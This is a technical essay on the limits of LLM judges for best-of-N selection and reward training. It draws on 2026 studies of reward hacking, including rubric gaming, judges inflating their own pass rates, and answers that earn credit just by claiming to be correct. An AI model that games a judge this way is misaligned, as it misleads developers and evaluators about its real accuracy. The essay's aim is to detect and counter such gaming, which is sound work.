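The judge's scores for other traits would also mislead the developer. Its accuracy and clarity scores correlate at 0.60, so selecting for accuracy also raises the chosen answer's clarity score by 0.60 × 1.77 = 1.06. True clarity rises by only 0.6 × 0.30 × 1.77 = 0.32. A developer who checked the result with the same judge would therefore greatly overestimate the improvement in clarity. Checking with the automatic metric is safer, but only if its bias is unrelated to the judge's. The metric's accuracy score rises by 0.53 if the biases are unrelated and by 0.78 if they correlate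 at 0.5, although the chosen answers are equally accurate in both cases.

This calculation assumes that accuracy, bias and error are normally distributed and uncorrelated, and that the 16 answers are independent draws. It also assumes that the loadings hold among answers to the same question, whereas most published correlations mix answers to many questions. If formal wording and accuracy were correlated at −0.5, the gain in accuracy would fall from 1.06 to 0.58.

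### Why heavier optimisation can do worse

Under these assumptions, selecting from more answers always helps. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers would raise accuracy by 1.94 standard deviations and the bias by 2.27. But the loadings describe ordinary outputs and may not hold for the unusual ones that a long search also finds.

Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a sentence that raises the judge's score by six standard deviations, such as a claim that experts have verified the answer, but that these answers are of average accuracy. The table shows the average gain in accuracy from choosing the highest-scoring answer.

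| Answers to choose from | No such answers | One in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 1.94 | 0.82 |

The trick is too rare to matter when a search chooses from 16 answers. With 1,000 answers, it appears in 63% of searches, and an answer that uses it almost always wins, so the accuracy of the chosen answer falls while its score keeps rising. If a matrix were computed on a few hundred ordinary answers, those answers would probably include no example of the trick.

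Training can make such tricks common. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, so a trick that starts in one answer in 1,000 can spread to most of them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, much as the score model does. It defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias while true quality stays the same or falls.

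This problem predates LLM judges. *RubricArmor* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that optimising a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowered the reward from a better "gold" model. In 2024, the AlpacaEval leaderboard introduced length-controlled win rates, which estimate how often a system would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. This method adjusts for length bias but not for other biases.

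### Experiments on choosing the best answer

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 across all answers but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer with the highest GPT-5 score achieved 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. Under the normal model, that share would equal the within-prompt correlation, or 27%. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and tied two answers in 67% of comparisons, which may have reduced the gain.

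Most of the 0.47 correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores came from agreement about which prompts had good answers. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. These figures imply that differences among answers to the same prompt contributed only 0.06 to the correlation. A developer who wants to choose between answers to the same prompt should therefore subtract each prompt's average before computing the matrix.

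Asking the judge to compare two answers directly, instead of scoring each one, raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both figures are inflated because the test included 500 pairs in which one answer was deliberately bad. The advantage also did not always hold when the judge chose among four answers. Landesberg took the reference scores from an existing dataset and did not establish that people had produced them.

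*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports a clearer success. Two LLM judges chose among 4 to 40 answers, and another model graded the winners. Compared with taking a single answer, selection raised the grade by 7.8 points with four answers and by 17.2 points with 40. The gain grew by a factor of 2.2, close to the 2.1 that the normal model predicts, with no sign of the decline in the table above. However, one of the judges, GPT-OSS-20B, was from the same family as the grader, GPT-OSS-120B, and a bias they shared would have grown at the same rate as a real improvement.

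Program code allows a stricter test, because running it shows whether it works. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had the small model Qwen3-1.7B write 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems and then judge them without running them. Choosing the solutions that the judge accepted raised the judge's pass rate from about 47% to 88%, but the share that passed hidden unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A larger judge from the same family also overestimated the chosen solutions by 38 percentage points.

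A judge that does well on pairs may still struggle to find the best of several outputs. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether judges could pick out one verified piece of work by a research agent from a set containing four to seven flawed versions. They were less accurate than when they compared the verified work with a single flawed version. Some decline is inevitable, since guessing succeeds half the time with two candidates and at most a fifth of the time with five or more. Even so, pairwise accuracy overstates how often a judge will find the best of many candidates.

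### Training a model on its own verdicts

Zhou also trained models on a judge's verdicts. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was trained to prefer answers like those it had accepted. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share of correct answers went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When training rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's pass rate hardly changed, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts rather than the training procedure itself.

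Judges that played no part in the training also accepted wrong answers. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that accepted an answer only if all three agreed still passed 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou used such a panel as the reward, the share of wrong answers it passed rose from 41% to 73%, and a separate 14-billion-parameter judge also accepted wrong answers more often. In one check, the accepted wrong answers became shorter on average, so a correction for length would not have helped.

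These results come from small models under conditions chosen to expose the problem. Zhou kept accuracy near 20% by making the model answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. The judge can overstate accuracy by no more than the share of answers that are wrong, so a more accurate model leaves less room for overstatement. When the model was allowed to reason, the overstatement was 9 to 13 points. On factual questions that the model answered correctly 89% of the time, the judge slightly underestimated its accuracy. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, three of five training runs showed significant inflation and two showed none.

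Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one reduced its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. Only telling it to recompute the answer had left the rate at 71.9%. In a related version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the proposed answer and accepted only exact matches. With that verdict as the reward, it accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers during training, but the trained model's accuracy still didn't improve. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that can be matched exactly, so it doesn't directly apply to scores for clarity or helpfulness.

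### Training on rubrics

Developers often score open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with either the weaker GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three frontier models from different companies checked the criteria that each judge had newly credited.

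On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge had lost a quarter of its peak gain by the end of training, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving.

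Using a better judge did not correct the flaws in the rubric. After medical training with the strong judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they compared them without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but relevance fell by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors and other things it should avoid.

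The rubric score therefore behaved much like a completeness score, although it was labeled a quality score. Reducing the judge's method variance would not fix this, because the rubric defines the wrong trait. The evidence that answers became worse also comes from models, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule out errors that all of those models share.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans, using a fixed copy of the original model to grade each plan against a rubric drawn from a published paper. They then had 25 machine-learning experts compare plans from the trained and original models for 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal.

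| Criterion | Comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

Training on a judge's scores can thus produce improvements that people recognise, but the gains did not extend to every quality. Two precautions may have helped. The researchers penalised plans longer than 750 words, because plans in early runs had been much longer. They also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade plans throughout development, and they chose the version from step 100 of training. From about step 120, the training judge's overall score kept rising, but Claude's no longer rose with it.

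Claude's score for cost and effort fell during training, while the training judge's score for the same quality rose. The experts later found the same weakness as Claude, rating the plans less feasible. An overall score would have hidden this weakness, so each trait is worth tracking with at least two methods during training.

A difference between two judges' scores can have more than one cause. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge's score rose, peaked and then declined while the training judge's score kept rising. The paper treats this as a sign of reward hacking, because a constant bias, such as greater severity, would only shift the stronger judge's curve up or down. But the stronger judge's score could also fall if it penalized a harmless style that the training judge rewarded. Human ratings of a few hundred outputs from before and after the peak would help to decide between these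 explanations.

### Why the matrix has to be computed again

Selection changes the correlations in a matrix even if every loading stays the same. If a judge scores 16 answers to each of many questions for accuracy, and only the highest-scoring answer to each question is kept, the scores of the remaining answers are all high. This narrower range reduces the judge's correlation with true accuracy from 0.60 to 0.38 and with people's accuracy scores from 0.48 to 0.28. Accuracy and the judge's bias were unrelated across all the answers, but they correlate at −0.42 among the winners, because a less accurate winner probably had more of the formal wording that the judge favors.

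Selection alone can lower the correlation among selected answers, so a lower correlation does not prove that the judge is making a new kind of error. The developer should compare the observed drop with the drop that selection alone would cause. A larger drop suggests that the loadings have changed.

The changes can be much larger after training. Zhou's judge accepted correct answers 31.3 percentage points more often than wrong ones before training, but only 5.9 points more often afterward. Together with the acceptance rates, these figures imply that the correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth fell from about 0.28 to 0.09. The share of correct answers had barely changed, so there was still about as much variation in correctness for the judge to detect. A developer who relied on the original matrix would therefore have overestimated the judge's validity after training.

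Training can also remove nearly all the variation in a score. In one run described in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers received full marks on the rubric for 41.2% of questions. The rubric score doesn't vary within such a group, so its correlation with any other measure is undefined there. Many answers had earned credit just by claiming to be correct. When a model regraded answers with instructions not to reward such claims on their own, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

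A small test can check whether the original loadings still hold after selection. For each of 100 new questions, the developer gives the human panel the answer with the highest judge score and another picked at random, without saying which is which. The panel scores both for accuracy, clarity and concision. If the loadings in the worked example still hold, the selected answers should average 0.85 standard deviations higher on the panel's accuracy scores and 0.25 higher on each of the other two traits. The standard error of each difference is about 0.14, so the test can detect a large shortfall in accuracy, but measuring the smaller gains well would take several hundred questions.

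If the score is used for training, the developer should repeat the test at intervals and add ordinary answers from the current model. A full matrix on those answers shows which correlations have changed. If people's accuracy scores still agree with fact-checks but the judge's no longer do, the judge has become the weak method. If the judge's scores for different qualities have all become more correlated with each other, its bias probably accounts for more of the remaining variance.

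### Controlled edits

Even a matrix computed on the right outputs contains only correlations. Evaluators can complement it with controlled edits, like those that revealed judges confusing criteria. They change an answer's wording without changing its accuracy, or change its accuracy while changing the wording as little as possible.

Chen and colleagues tested whether seven judges notice overclaiming in four domains, using edits that changed only the wording and edits that changed the claim. On average, the judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the wording-only edits (invariance) but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits to the claim (sensitivity).

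Neither measure is useful alone. A judge that gave every text the same verdict would have perfect invariance and no sensitivity, while one that changed its verdict after any edit would have the reverse. Averaging the two measures would give both of these useless judges 0.5. The cut-off between verdicts matters as well, because a judge on the borderline changes its verdict more easily. The high average for invariance is partly a result of the researchers' choice of cut-offs that kept it at 0.90 or above, which makes sensitivity the more informative figure. It varied widely:

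| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |

Some verdict changes after a meaningful edit could be random. The judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of wording-only edits, so about 26 of the 32 percentage points of average sensitivity exceed that background rate. The results combine all four domains, so they don't show whether the judges did better in some than in others.

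Both measures depend on knowing which edits changed the correct verdict. Three people read each original sentence and its edited version in random order, along with the evidence, without knowing which was the original. They said which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported. An edit counted only if the majority's answer matched the edit's purpose, which left 246 of 288 edits to the claim and 96 of 190 wording-only edits. A model making these decisions might have missed the same changes as the judges. In an early version of the study, a model checked whether each edit strengthened the claim, and it rejected all 12 verified edits that made a claim more confident.

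Chen and colleagues excluded padding and added explanation from the wording-only set because the annotators often disagreed about whether these edits changed a claim. The invariance of 0.945 therefore does not cover edits to length. Some early padding used phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim of their own. *BabelJudge* (2026) avoids this by repeating sentences already in the answer, which makes the answer longer and worse without adding content. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had six graduate students compare 500 answers edited for length and tone with the originals to check for any change in quality.

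The *Judge Reliability Harness* (March 2026) combined edits that should reverse a judge's verdict with edits that should not. Chen and colleagues later presented their study as the first to test whether judges respond to changes in the quality being judged, but its main advance over the Harness is that people decided which edits belonged in which set.

Edits can show that a change causes a score to move, even if that change is rare in ordinary outputs or always occurs with better quality, but they can't show how much of the variance in a set of scores the effect accounts for. Suppose padding experiments show that a judge adds half a point for every 100 extra words. If the lengths of a system's answers have a standard deviation of 20 words, this bonus contributes a variance of only 0.01 to the scores, compared with 0.56 if the standard deviation is 150 words. The edits would give the same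 result in both cases, but the bonus would distort a correlation matrix far more in the second.

A matrix can also reveal a bias that nobody thought to test for, because any preference that affects several traits raises the correlations among a judge's scores. But it may not reveal that a judge misses a particular kind of error. If answers range from excellent to terrible, a judge can agree closely with people overall and still overlook a single changed word that makes a claim false. This matters when a developer selects among several good answers, which may differ only in such details.

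Low sensitivity also indicates where training might go wrong. The judges changed their verdicts after only 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge, such as "may" or "suggests", so a score from such a judge would do little to discourage overconfident claims. If another part of the reward favoured confident writing, training could remove hedges that the evidence required, and the accuracy score would barely fall. A developer can test for this by restoring justified hedges in the trained model's answers and checking whether the judge scores the restored versions higher.
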